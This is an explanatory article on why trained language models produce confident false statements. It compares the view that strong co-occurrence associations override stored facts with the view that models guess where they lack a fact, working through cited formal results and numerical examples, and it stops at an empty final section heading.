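# Co-occurrence statistics as a cause of confident false statements by trained models

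## How a model comes to assert what usually accompanies the context

Language models, image-captioning systems and coding assistants sometimes produce fluent but false statements, usually called *hallucinations*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, which is generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also includes fluent text that is factually wrong or has no outside evidence behind it. One of its examples is an answer that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. The mistake is hardly arbitrary, because Jeddah is one of the country's largest cities and a great deal of text about Saudi Arabia mentions it.

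In many errors, the output contains something that usually accompanies the context but is not true this time. An obvious possible cause is *co-occurrence*, the appearance of two items (words, objects, package names) in the same training document, image or file.

### Next-token training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on a large body of text, the corpus, by adjusting its parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

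loss = average of −log P(actual next token | preceding text)

P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is a *conditional probability*, the share of cases with B in which A also holds. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gave that token 0.01.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each next word follows the context in the corpus. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives the example of "The United", which occurs many times with different continuations. If "States" followed it 80 times in 100 and "Kingdom" 15 times, the best probabilities would be 0.80 and 0.15. The loss formula does not include whether a statement is true. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) point out in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language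 Models* that training encourages the use of any statistical pattern that helps to predict the next word.

Most long contexts occur once in a corpus or never, so a model has to predict the next word from smaller regularities, and fairly simple ones account for much of its behavior. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of models. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities these models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. The test words came from ordinary sentences, where the next word seldom depends on a fact about the world, so the figure doesn't show how much of factual recall these quantities explain.

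Models also learn the simple regularities first. The snapshots tracked single-word frequencies early in training, then pairs, then longer sequences. In Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, small networks learned a fixed association between two tokens before they learned to find the right token in the context. The finished Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, shows the same tension. After "Madrid is located in", it gives "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), models exploited surface co-occurrence at first, but their later gains diverged from it.

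### Measuring association

Conditional probability alone is a poor measure of association, because a word like "the" is probable after almost anything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for how common each item is:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ] = log [ P(y | x) / P(y) ]

P(x, y) is the probability of finding x and y together. PMI is zero if the two items are independent, positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often. With logarithms to base 2, a PMI of 3 means they occur together eight times as often as expected by chance.

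Next-word prediction breaks down exactly into terms of this kind. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, derive the following from the definition of conditional probability:

log P(next word | context) = log P(next word) + a sum of PMI terms, one for each earlier word

The logarithm of a word's probability in context equals the logarithm of its base rate plus, for each earlier word, the amount by which that word raises or lowers its chances, given the words in between. This identity holds for any probability distribution, so it cannot reveal how a model does its computing. It does show that association contributes to correct answers as well as errors, since "Ottawa" and "Toronto" both get their probability after "The capital of Canada is" from a base rate plus associations. The difference lies in which associations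 the model has captured, and the crude ones seem easier to recover. When Wang and colleagues trained simple linear readouts on the internals of Pythia-1B, these explained 89% of the variance in the logarithm of single-word frequency, 63% for two-word pointwise mutual information (PMI) and 18% for the three-word term. The readouts show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

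This reliance on association is often useful. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied PMI to words and found that pairs with a high value are usually related in meaning, such as "drink" with "coffee" or "answer" with "telephone", according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026). Countries do appear near their capitals, and sinks near taps, so a model needs these associations to be useful.

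An association misleads a model because it carries no information about how two things are related. Zhang and colleagues showed this with invented facts. They took LLaMA 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and trained it further on plain statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each phrased in ten ways. The model then answered every simple question correctly, but it gave the city about the same probability after "is not" as after "is", and it correctly answered only 38.8% of questions that required chaining two facts. Another copy learned the same facts from text that linked the items only indirectly, and it scored 92.5% on the chained questions. The experiment used 20 pairs of facts and a short round of extra training, so it shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in a model's main training.

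### A worked example: the capital of Canada

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) opens with a hypothetical example in which "Canada" appears in the same document as "Toronto" 246 times, "Ottawa" 19 times and "London" 8 times. Kang and Choi then test the idea on real models.

On these three cities alone the total is 273, so Toronto's share is about 90%, Ottawa's 7% and London's 3%. A model that looked only at "Canada" would answer "Toronto" every time it picked the likeliest city. The question also contains the word "capital", which should favour Ottawa, and Bayes' rule gives the amount of favour required:

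P(Ottawa | Canada, capital) / P(Toronto | Canada, capital) = (19 / 246) × [ P(capital | Canada, Ottawa) / P(capital | Canada, Toronto) ]

Since 246 / 19 is about 13, "capital" must be more than about 13 times as likely to appear in an Ottawa document as in a Toronto document for the right answer to win. Suppose it appears in 15 of the 19 Ottawa documents and 10 of the 246 Toronto documents. The ratio is about 19, and Ottawa wins by 15 to 10. If another ten Toronto documents contain the word because they discuss capital markets or the provincial capital of Ontario, it is still almost ten times as likely to appear in an Ottawa document, but Toronto wins by 20 to 15, even though every document could be true.

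Real models produce something of the same form. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, split the predictions of several model families into two factors:

P(word | context) ∝ (overall frequency of the word)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ measures how heavily the prediction depends on a word's overall frequency. It falls as the context becomes more informative, so it is lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after "In this world, we can find the". The formula starts from a word's frequency in the whole corpus, whereas the Canada calculation starts from its frequency alongside one country's name. The result therefore supports the form of the argument but does not settle the case of Toronto.

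Current models don't get Canada's capital wrong, because their training text states it outright many times and those exact statements outweigh loose co-occurrence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that large models seldom err on facts that texts mention often. If co-occurrence counts like those in the Canada example cause errors anywhere, they should do so for rarely stated facts about subjects that often appear alongside another term.

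### What counts as an association error

An *association error* is a false assertion whose content co-occurs with the context more often in the training data than the true answer does. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises nearly the same idea under the name "shortcut", meaning a candidate answer that appears more often in the training data than the correct one, although the evidence in the prompt favours the correct one. Both definitions concern counts in the data, so an error that meets either definition was not necessarily caused by those counts.

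A model may also repeat a falsehood from its training data, such as a popular misconception. Kalai and colleagues classify this as "garbage in, garbage out". The remedy is to correct the data, but an association error can arise even from documents that contain no mistakes.

A model can also give a wrong answer by chance. Systems often pick the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so a model that gives Ottawa 0.9 and Toronto 0.1 will output "Toronto" about one time in ten. Always choosing the most likely answer prevents this error but not an association error, where the wrong answer is the most likely one.

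Models also guess when they have no strong association to draw on. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The answers vary because no particular wrong date dominates the text around Kalai's name.

Any of these errors may also be a *confabulation*, a false statement made with no sign of doubt. The term describes how the error appears to a reader, whatever its cause. "Possibly Toronto" would be an association error but not a confabulation, because it expresses doubt.

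### Three measures of confidence

"Confidence" means at least three things in this literature. *Answer probability* is the probability the model assigns to its answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. *Agreement* is the share of repeated runs on the same question that return the same answer. *Stated certainty* is the certainty expressed in the output, in words like "probably" or as a percentage.

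Answer probability, consistency across runs and certainty of wording can differ on a single question. If a model gives Toronto a probability of 0.6 and Ottawa 0.4 as the capital of Canada, ten runs with random sampling will return "Toronto" about six times, and ten runs that always take the most likely answer will return it every time. The output may read "The capital of Canada is Toronto", which expresses no doubt. Alansari and Luqman warn that detectors relying on a model's uncertainty often fail when the model is highly confident in a wrong answer, and association errors might be expected to produce such confidence.

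### Captions, facts and code

The typical error in image captioning is to mention an object that is not in the picture but would fit the scene. Ji and colleagues describe this as reporting non-existent objects at their expected position. For example, a caption for a photograph of a kitchen might mention a refrigerator when the frame shows only a worktop and cupboards. The context here is the image and the caption so far, and the model adds an object that often appears in images or captions with the objects actually shown.

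In *factual recall*, the context is the question, especially its subject, and what usually accompanies it is a name that often appears in the same documents. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a case from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, about the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve. The correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. Association strength here is Jaccard similarity, the number of documents containing both terms divided by the number containing either. Between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer it was 0.0785, about eight times the 0.0099 for the right answer. Between Adve's name and the wrong answer it was only 0.0006. The error therefore appears to come more from the answer's association with her profession than from its association with her, and whether an answer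 counts as the "usual" one can depend on which part of the question a researcher measures.

Code raises a further difficulty because an assistant can invent names. When asked for a script that reads tables from scanned documents, it might import a package that has a sensible name but was never published. The context is the request plus the code already written, and the companion is a package or function that often appears in files of that kind. A real package used in the wrong place fits the definition of an association error directly. But an invented name may never have occurred in the training data. In that case, its co-occurrence count is zero, and the association can only lie in its parts, such as a familiar prefix or a naming habit common among packages for that job.

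### Two explanations

One explanation of these errors is that the model has learned both the rare fact and a more common association from its training data, and the stronger association overrides the right answer, as Toronto does in the arithmetic above. The other explanation is that the model is guessing, because the fact was missing from the data or barely present, and both training and the usual scoring of tests reward a plausible answer over "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who argue for this view, show that training would produce errors even if the data contained no mistakes.

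The two explanations differ on whether the right answer was available to the model at all. If an association overrode it, rephrasing the question or inspecting the model's internals should often recover it, whereas a model that was guessing has no right answer to recover. An answer produced by a dominant association should also recur across runs with a high answer probability, while guesses should vary, as the birthdays did. Model size is less useful for telling the explanations apart, because a larger model may learn more rare facts and use context better, but may also learn the misleading associations more thoroughly.

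Checking whether the wrong answers are the statistically usual ones is a weaker test than it looks, even though it seems the most direct. Someone who doesn't know where a British musician was born does well to guess London. A model guessing in the same way would also give the answer that often appears with the context, and its mistakes would count as association errors even though no association had overridden anything.

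## The view that strong associations override the right answer

An association can override the right answer only if the model could otherwise have given that answer. Researchers who hold this view point out that a question usually suggests several answers. Most of its words fit a common answer, but one or two words, often rarer ones, rule that answer out. Training links the common words to the common answer more strongly than it links the deciding words to the right answer, so the model gives the common answer the higher probability. Three research groups have formalized this argument mathematically.

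### Associations that add up

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, reason that a model cannot memorise a continuation for every possible input, so it has to rely on parts of the input. Their unit is the *subsequence*, a group of tokens that appear in the same order as in the text but not necessarily side by side. "Singer … New York" is a subsequence of "The singer was born in New York". They measure the association between an input subsequence s and an output subsequence o with a generalised form of PMI:

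Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output | s in input) / P(o in output) ]

Unlike ordinary PMI, which describes a corpus, this score describes a model, because its probabilities cover realistic inputs and the model's outputs for them. Since nobody can list all those inputs, Sun and colleagues estimate the score by replacing random tokens of the original prompt with similar ones and recording how often o still appears when s is present.

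Sun and colleagues' main example comes from Olmo-7B, an open model with public training data. A prompt describes a successful singer born in New York and ends with "He is El". The right continuation is "Elvis Crespo", but the model gives a higher probability to "Elton John", who comes from England. Sun and colleagues attribute the error to "successful singer" and "El" outweighing "born in New York". Adding "He never watched the Lion King" to the prompt should count slightly against Elton John, who wrote songs for that film. Instead it makes his name more likely, because the association with the film affects the output despite the word "never".

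If the subsequences are independent of one another, their scores add up:

log P(o in output | input) = log P(o in output) + sum of Ψ(o, s) over all subsequences s of the input

The following invented scores, in natural logarithms, show how an irrelevant sentence can change the answer.

| Part of the prompt | Elton John | Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| "singer … El" | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "New York" | −0.5 | 2.0 |
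| "Lion King" | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total without "Lion King" | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Total with "Lion King" | 4.5 | 3.0 |

If both names have the same base rate, Elvis Crespo is about 1.6 times as likely as Elton John without the extra sentence, and Elton John is about 4.5 times as likely as Elvis Crespo with it. Sun and colleagues also assume equal base rates, which is convenient but unrealistic here because Elton John's name is far more common and probably has a higher base rate.

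Sun and colleagues then simplify further by comparing only the strongest association behind each answer. When the wrong answer's association is much stronger, the model makes an overconfident error. With two candidates and equal base rates, a gap of 3 gives the wrong answer a probability of about 95%. When the two associations are about equal, the answer depends on the random choice of tokens. A gap of 0.1 gives the wrong answer a probability of about 52%, so repeated runs would often give different answers. Both associations may also be close to zero, meaning nothing in the prompt points strongly to either answer. Sun and colleagues place rare subjects and facts that appear only once in the training data in this group.

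Sun and colleagues' framework covers both explanations in this dispute, because an error is a guess when the associations with the right and wrong answers are both weak. It supports the override view only when the wrong association is much stronger than the right one. Sun and colleagues use the framework to unify 15 causes of hallucination that earlier research had treated separately, including outdated training data, and they present this as an intuitive perspective rather than a rigorous proof. A framework that accommodates so many causes is hard to refute unless it also predicts which words will trigger which error.

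Their explanation of why common associations become stronger is more specific. For a simplified kind of attention (the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens), they derive a limit on how much the association between s and a next token y contributes to the adjustment of the parameters:

contribution ≤ constant × P(s in training text) × |predicted probability of y after s − actual share of y after s|

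Suppose one subsequence occurs in one training example in a thousand and the model's prediction is off by 0.1, while another occurs in one example in a million and the prediction is off by 0.9. The limit for the common subsequence is about 110 times higher, even though its error is smaller. This helps to explain how a common association becomes stronger than a rare one. But it also explains how a model could fail to learn the rare fact at all, in which case it would have no right answer to override.

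The independence assumption is the weakest part of the account. The proof requires subsequences to occur independently of one another, both in general and among inputs that lead to a given output. They cannot, because any input that contains "New York" also contains "New" and "York". Suppose these two words only ever appeared together, and together raised the log-probability of "Elvis Crespo" by 2. The sum would count "New", "York" and "New York" separately and raise it by 6, multiplying the probability by about 400 instead of about 7. Wang and colleagues' exact identity avoids this double counting because each of its terms measures what a word adds given the words in between.

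To defend the assumption, Sun and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can represent subsequences as nearly perpendicular vectors. Such vectors would keep the stored associations from interfering with one another, but they do not change how often words appear together in text. Sun and colleagues also choose the parameters by hand, so the proof does not show that training produces such vectors. Double counting matters less when one trigger dominates. The better evidence for their account is that the triggers they found in Olmo also tend to appear with the wrong answers in its training documents.

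### Knowledge overshadowing

A narrower account concerns pairs of facts that share part of their wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a different group from the one that invented the city of Copperton, define *knowledge overshadowing* for a prompt with two conditions, A and B. Condition A overshadows B when

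P(answer | A and B) ≈ P(answer | A)

In their example, a user asks for female researchers in deep learning and the model names Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. "Deep learning" has overshadowed "female", so the model gives roughly the answer it would have given if "female" had been left out of the question.

The result is a mixture of two true statements. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" share the word "Happy", and "New" and "Groundhog" distinguish them. If "Happy" dominates, the model may produce "Happy Groundhog Year", which combines the rarer phrase's beginning with the more common phrase's ending. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe such pairs with two ratios:

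relative popularity P = number of statements of the common fact / number of statements of the rarer fact

relative length L = (tokens in the shared part + tokens in the distinguishing part) / tokens in the distinguishing part

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second ratio, L, with the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completes with "Kim Jong Un". The distinguishing part is "singer", one token, and the shared part has six, so L is 7. A distinguishing word has less influence on the output when more shared text surrounds it. When they told GPT-4o in a short prompt that a dead cat was put in Schrödinger's box, it gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When they surrounded the word "dead" with a longer description of the thought experiment, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that was alive at the start.

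Their measure of overshadowing is the *relative hallucination rate* R. It divides the probability of the common answer after the rarer fact's prompt, where it is wrong, by its probability after the common fact's prompt, where it is right. If R is 1, the distinguishing words make no difference to that probability. In models trained on artificial data, R followed a logarithmic law:

R = α × log(P / P₀)

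Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of relative popularity adds the same amount to R, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 has the same effect as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The law has the same form for relative length and model size. It can hold only over a limited range, because R would otherwise rise without limit.

Unlike an explanation based on rarity, this account holds that only the ratio between a fact's statements and its rival's matters. A fact stated 10 times when its rival is stated 100 times should be at the same risk as a fact stated 10,000 times when its rival is stated 100,000 times, though a model is much more likely to have learned the second fact. Zhang and colleagues hold that a dominant fact can overshadow even one that is not rare. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise attributes errors to the relative strength of competing associations rather than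 to rarity alone. But in the natural-language training sets of the 2025 study, the rarer fact appears once while the common one appears up to 100 times. Errors that increase with the common fact's count while the rarer fact's count stays fixed support the competition account, but they do not show that a fact stated thousands of times is at the same risk.

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as over-generalisation: the model extends the common pattern to cases where it does not hold. Their theoretical support is a generalisation bound, a limit on a model's error on new examples of a kind that it has trained on. In words, it is:

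error on new statements of the common fact ≲ training error + 2μ × model complexity + √( log(1/δ) / 2m )

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Here m is the number of statements of the common fact, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and μ measures how sharply the loss changes with the model's scores. As the shared part gets longer, μ shrinks. When m grows a hundredfold, the last term falls to a tenth. The bound therefore falls as the common fact is stated more often and the shared part gets longer, but the hallucination rate rises under the same conditions.

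However, the bound does not explain the errors. It covers only the common fact, holds the number of statements of the rarer fact fixed, and contains no term for the model's error on the rarer fact. A model that answered both questions correctly would also satisfy the bound. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it can fall while the actual error stays the same. The derivation allows just one distinguishing token and assumes that, late in training, the model's probabilities approach those in the data. If they did so for the rarer fact too, there would be no overshadowing. The explanation is therefore still a hypothesis, supported by two parallel trends.

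The definition is more useful than the bound because it suggests a test. If a user deletes the deciding word and the output probabilities hardly change, the word had little influence. The 2024 study uses such deletions to warn of an error before the model answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* points out that a deletion can change the grammar of the prompt or make it unlike ordinary text, so the probabilities could change for reasons unrelated to the deleted word's meaning. Replacing the word with a neutral one reduces this problem.

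### Competing paths to an answer

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Yangfan Hu, Xuhan Tong and colleagues, treats the error as a wrong inference from the prompt. A *key* is a prominent cue in the prompt, and a *task* is the operation or relation that the cue calls up. Each pair of key and task forms a path to an answer, and the model's prediction averages over all paths:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over paths of P(path | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, path)

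The term P(path | prompt) is the *posterior*, the weight of a path once the prompt is given. Before the prompt, each path has a *prior*, which Hu and colleagues equate with how often its key and task appear together in the training data. Their main theorem compares the shortcut path, which is by definition the more frequent one, with the right path:

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ (prior of shortcut path / prior of right path) × (P(shortcut answer | shortcut path) / P(right answer | right path)) ≳ 1

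If the shortcut path is nine times as frequent as the correct path and each path gives its own answer a probability of 0.9, the shortcut answer gets about 0.81 and the right answer about 0.09. By a second theorem, whenever the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, the distance between its probabilities and the ideal ones is at least half the sum of the model's margin for the wrong answer and the ideal margin for the right one.

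Hu and colleagues describe two ways a strong association can lead a model to a wrong answer. In *key selection bias*, the model follows the wrong cue, or key. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking. The cue that should decide the answer is "car wash", since the car has to be there. In *task retrieval bias*, the model finds the right cue but retrieves the wrong relation. In their example, a prompt gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as options and describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. The model may still answer "Einstein", since texts overwhelmingly connect him with that theory. The distinction is not firm, because Hu and colleagues also attribute the Einstein error to a common key dominating a rarer one.

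The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- Only two keys and two tasks have any appreciable weight.
- The prompt does not change the odds between the two keys, or between the two tasks once the key is fixed.
- Each path leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and the shortcut path favours its answer at least as strongly as the right path favours the right one.

The assumption about the odds contains much of what the theorem is supposed to show. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a prompt equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the prompt's evidence. Hu and colleagues set that strength to 1, so the more frequent path is automatically the more likely one. In the example of Canada's capital, the word "capital" would favour neither Ottawa nor Toronto, and the odds would be 246 to 19 for Toronto. A model that gave no weight to the deciding evidence would certainly make such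 errors, but the assumption doesn't explain why a model would ignore that evidence.

Hu and colleagues reply that the assumption applies when the two candidates rarely appeared together in the training data. The model has then had no chance to learn how their relative importance depends on context, so it falls back on how frequent each one is. If they often appeared together, the model can use the prompt to tell which matters, and it may avoid the error. Errors should therefore concentrate on pairs that rarely appeared together, but Hu and colleagues could not test this because the developers of the models they studied do not publish their training data. A model may also learn from similar cases how to weigh two cues it has never seen together. Einstein and Fermi appear together in plenty of writing about physics, so the paper's own example seems to fall outside the situation Hu and colleagues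 describe.

An extension in the appendix is more convincing. It lets the prompt strengthen or weaken each path by up to a factor B, and the shortcut paths still outweigh the right ones if their combined prior is more than B² times as large. For example, if the prompt can change each weight up to threefold, the threshold is a ninefold advantage. The theorem then becomes quantitative, with frequent associations overriding the right answer when their advantage is too large for the prompt's evidence to correct. Nobody has measured B, and it is presumably larger in models that use context well.

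The proof of the main theorem also drops a factor that can matter. A key may call up many tasks besides these two, and the proof ignores differences in how often each key does so. Suppose both keys are equally common, the shortcut task accounts for 72% of the shortcut key's uses, and the right task accounts for 8% of the right key's uses. The formula then gives the shortcut its ninefold advantage. But if the two tasks together cover 80% of the shortcut key's uses and 10% of the right key's, the full calculation gives odds of 0.9 to 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. Those odds only slightly favor the shortcut, so an error would look like a guess.

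### Direction, known facts and confidence

On all three accounts, the wrong answer should be more strongly associated with the prompt than the right one, and changing the prompt should shift the error predictably, as with the Lion King sentence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a human audit of 500 confident hallucinations that fits this expectation. In 44.2% of cases, the model had substituted a close neighbour from the same topic, such as Ian Fleming for John le Carré. In another 31.8%, it had chosen a more typical or prominent example, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. Only 9.4% were plausible numbers or similar-sounding names where the model had no relevant knowledge. However, the audit covered only confident errors, and a model that was guessing could also answer Saskatoon.

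The less famous of two names can have the stronger association. Hu and colleagues found that models confused two scientists less often when the wrong one was more famous. They conclude that the shortcut comes from a specific link, such as one between a person and an award or institution. A test that used overall fame to predict a model's wrong answers could therefore miss the effect.

The override view also predicts errors on facts that the model can state correctly in other contexts. Rarity may explain which facts a model stores, but *When the Wrong Key Wins* argues that it does not explain why a model that answers the component questions correctly picks the wrong name when a longer prompt combines them. On the override view, this happens because the longer prompt adds a competing association. Hu and colleagues report many errors of this kind. An error on a fact that appears in the training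 data does not by itself establish an override, since the model may never have learned the fact.

Finally, the view predicts high confidence in wrong answers, measured by answer probability and agreement between runs, but only where the imbalance is large. The theorem of Hu and colleagues requires only that the wrong answer be more likely than the right one, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would satisfy it. More precisely, confidence in wrong answers should rise with the strength of the association, as *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* found for both agreement and stated certainty. None of the formulas covers how certain the wording sounds. *The Alignment Paradox* attributes the lack of hesitation in the wording to later training on human preferences, which could make a guess sound as certain as an override.

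## The view that models guess where they lack the fact

Many wrong answers can be explained without assuming that co-occurrence overrode a fact the model had stored, because the model may be guessing. A model can lack a fact that was in its training data if it had no room to store it. The mathematical results behind this view do not rely on co-occurrence.

### Facts that appear only once

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) extends the idea to whole statements. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a group with a probability of one in a million, the average frequency of those statements in real text is also one in a million. This is a modest requirement, since a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would meet it.

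Next-token training pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model gave too much total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. A model whose loss is at a minimum therefore cannot have this fault.

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and on which day. Arithmetic facts are not arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rules. Kalai and Vempala also assume ideal data, in which every document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact.

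For a given kind of fact, the *singleton rate* is the share of statements in the training data whose fact appears there only once. I. J. Good published the reasoning behind it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus lacks its fact, so the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks.

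The bound on errors is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small corrections

The proof has three steps, here with the 20% from the example:

1. About 20% of future true statements will give facts that the corpus lacks.
2. A calibrated model must give statements outside the corpus about 20% of its total probability. Its probabilities are averages of the true ones over groups of statements. Averaging can shift probability from unseen statements to seen ones, but only slightly, because the seen ones are so few by comparison.
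3. Among the unseen statements, false ones vastly outnumber true ones, and nothing in the data tells them apart. Nearly all of the 20% therefore falls on falsehoods.

The errors in this proof are about facts absent from the corpus, and the singletons serve only to estimate how many such facts there are. A model could memorise every singleton and still make as many errors as the bound requires.

Kalai and Vempala's version has no questions in it, only free generation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their 2025 paper, cover questions and the answer "I don't know". With N training examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

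hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − miscalibration

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model trained only to predict the next token should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That minimum is approximate. With 364 wrong answers per birthday and a perfectly calibrated model, the formula guarantees about 19% errors for a billion training examples, but only about 8% for a million. The formula also assumes that people come up in users' questions in the same proportions as in the training data, so famous people count for more.

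Training cannot depend on answers that the data do not contain, so the proof in the article's supplement treats those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. No model could do better than chance on them. The supplement also describes a calibrated learner that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random among the possible answers to the other questions.

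Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between singleton rate and hallucination on very simple models, which trained on 10,000 statements about films and generated each item from the one just before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope a perfectly calibrated model would show, but it is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% at an unchanged singleton rate, which supports the theory's claim that calibration affects hallucination.

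The bound applies to models fresh from next-token training, and later training can break the calibration that the bound depends on. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated.

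The other limit is that the bound doesn't explain errors on facts that appear more than once. If no fact is a singleton, the lower bound on the error rate is zero. That fits the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong, but it doesn't account for invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications appear in several places, such as CVs, indexes and web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

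### Facts that do not fit in memory

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) isolate the effect of capacity by removing other causes of false statements. In their setting, the training data contain every fact and no errors. The model only has to judge whether a claim is one of those facts, and it may reject any claim. It is limited only by the number of bits it has for storing the facts, which follow no pattern.

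Data structures called filters do the same job. Suppose a program has to store the seven-digit phone numbers of 1,000 people. A full number takes about 23 bits, but the program has only 3 bits per person, so it stores each number as one of eight codes. To check whether a number belongs to a particular person, the program computes the number's code and compares it with the stored one. The right number always passes. About one in eight wrong numbers also passes, or about 1.25 million per person, and the program cannot distinguish these from the right one.

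Guo and Li prove that this pattern is optimal when facts are rare among plausible claims and a logarithmic loss, like that of next-token training, measures the errors. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. In the best arrangement, every fact gets the same high score, a share q of the false claims gets that score too, and all other false claims get 0. The memory needed is:

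bits per fact = log₂(1 / q)

With 3 bits, q is 1/8, as in the phone example. Each further bit halves it.

If the model expressed doubt about the false claims it cannot rule out by giving them middling scores, it would add to its loss without saving memory. It saves memory only where a false claim has the same score as the facts. A cut-off does not help either, since any cut-off that lets the facts through also lets these false claims through. Forgetting a fact completely would mean giving it a score of 0, which makes the logarithmic loss infinite.

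The result depends on treating forgetting this harshly. Guo and Li also analyse models that accept or reject each claim and may reject some facts. By their formula, a model with 3 bits per fact that rejected half of all facts could cut its acceptance of false claims from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 255. In a very large universe of claims, it could not reach zero without enormous memory or rejecting everything. A model with limited memory can thus hallucinate much less if its developers accept that it will often decline to confirm true claims.

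Small experiments fit the theory. Guo and Li trained tiny transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some false strings scored as high as the true ones, and more did when training put more weight on recognising true strings. In the model with 15,145 parameters, the information implied by the scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates. They also adapted the language model Qwen3.5-2B to recognise either 10,000 random numbers or 10,000 real book numbers (ISBNs). Across 12 runs, the information was 14–22% above the minimum, with no clear difference between the two kinds of number.

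Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters could have a budget of only 3 bits per fact, because arbitrary facts compete for space with grammar, reasoning and other patterns that reduce the loss more. The adapted model stored only about 0.2 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 in the tiny models. Nobody has measured how many bits a leading model uses to store a typical rare fact, so the theorem identifies a possible cause without showing how many real errors it accounts for.

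The theorem complicates two of the tests that might separate guessing from overriding. When a false claim gets the same score as the facts, the model gives it high confidence, so a high probability for a wrong answer does not prove that an association overrode the right one. Under the theorem, a model can also store a fact only in part. In the phone example, if the program were given one right number and three wrong ones, it would rule out all three wrong ones about two-thirds of the time, although it could never produce the right number unaided. A correct choice from a list is therefore weak evidence that the model could have recalled the answer.

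### Judging an answer and generating one

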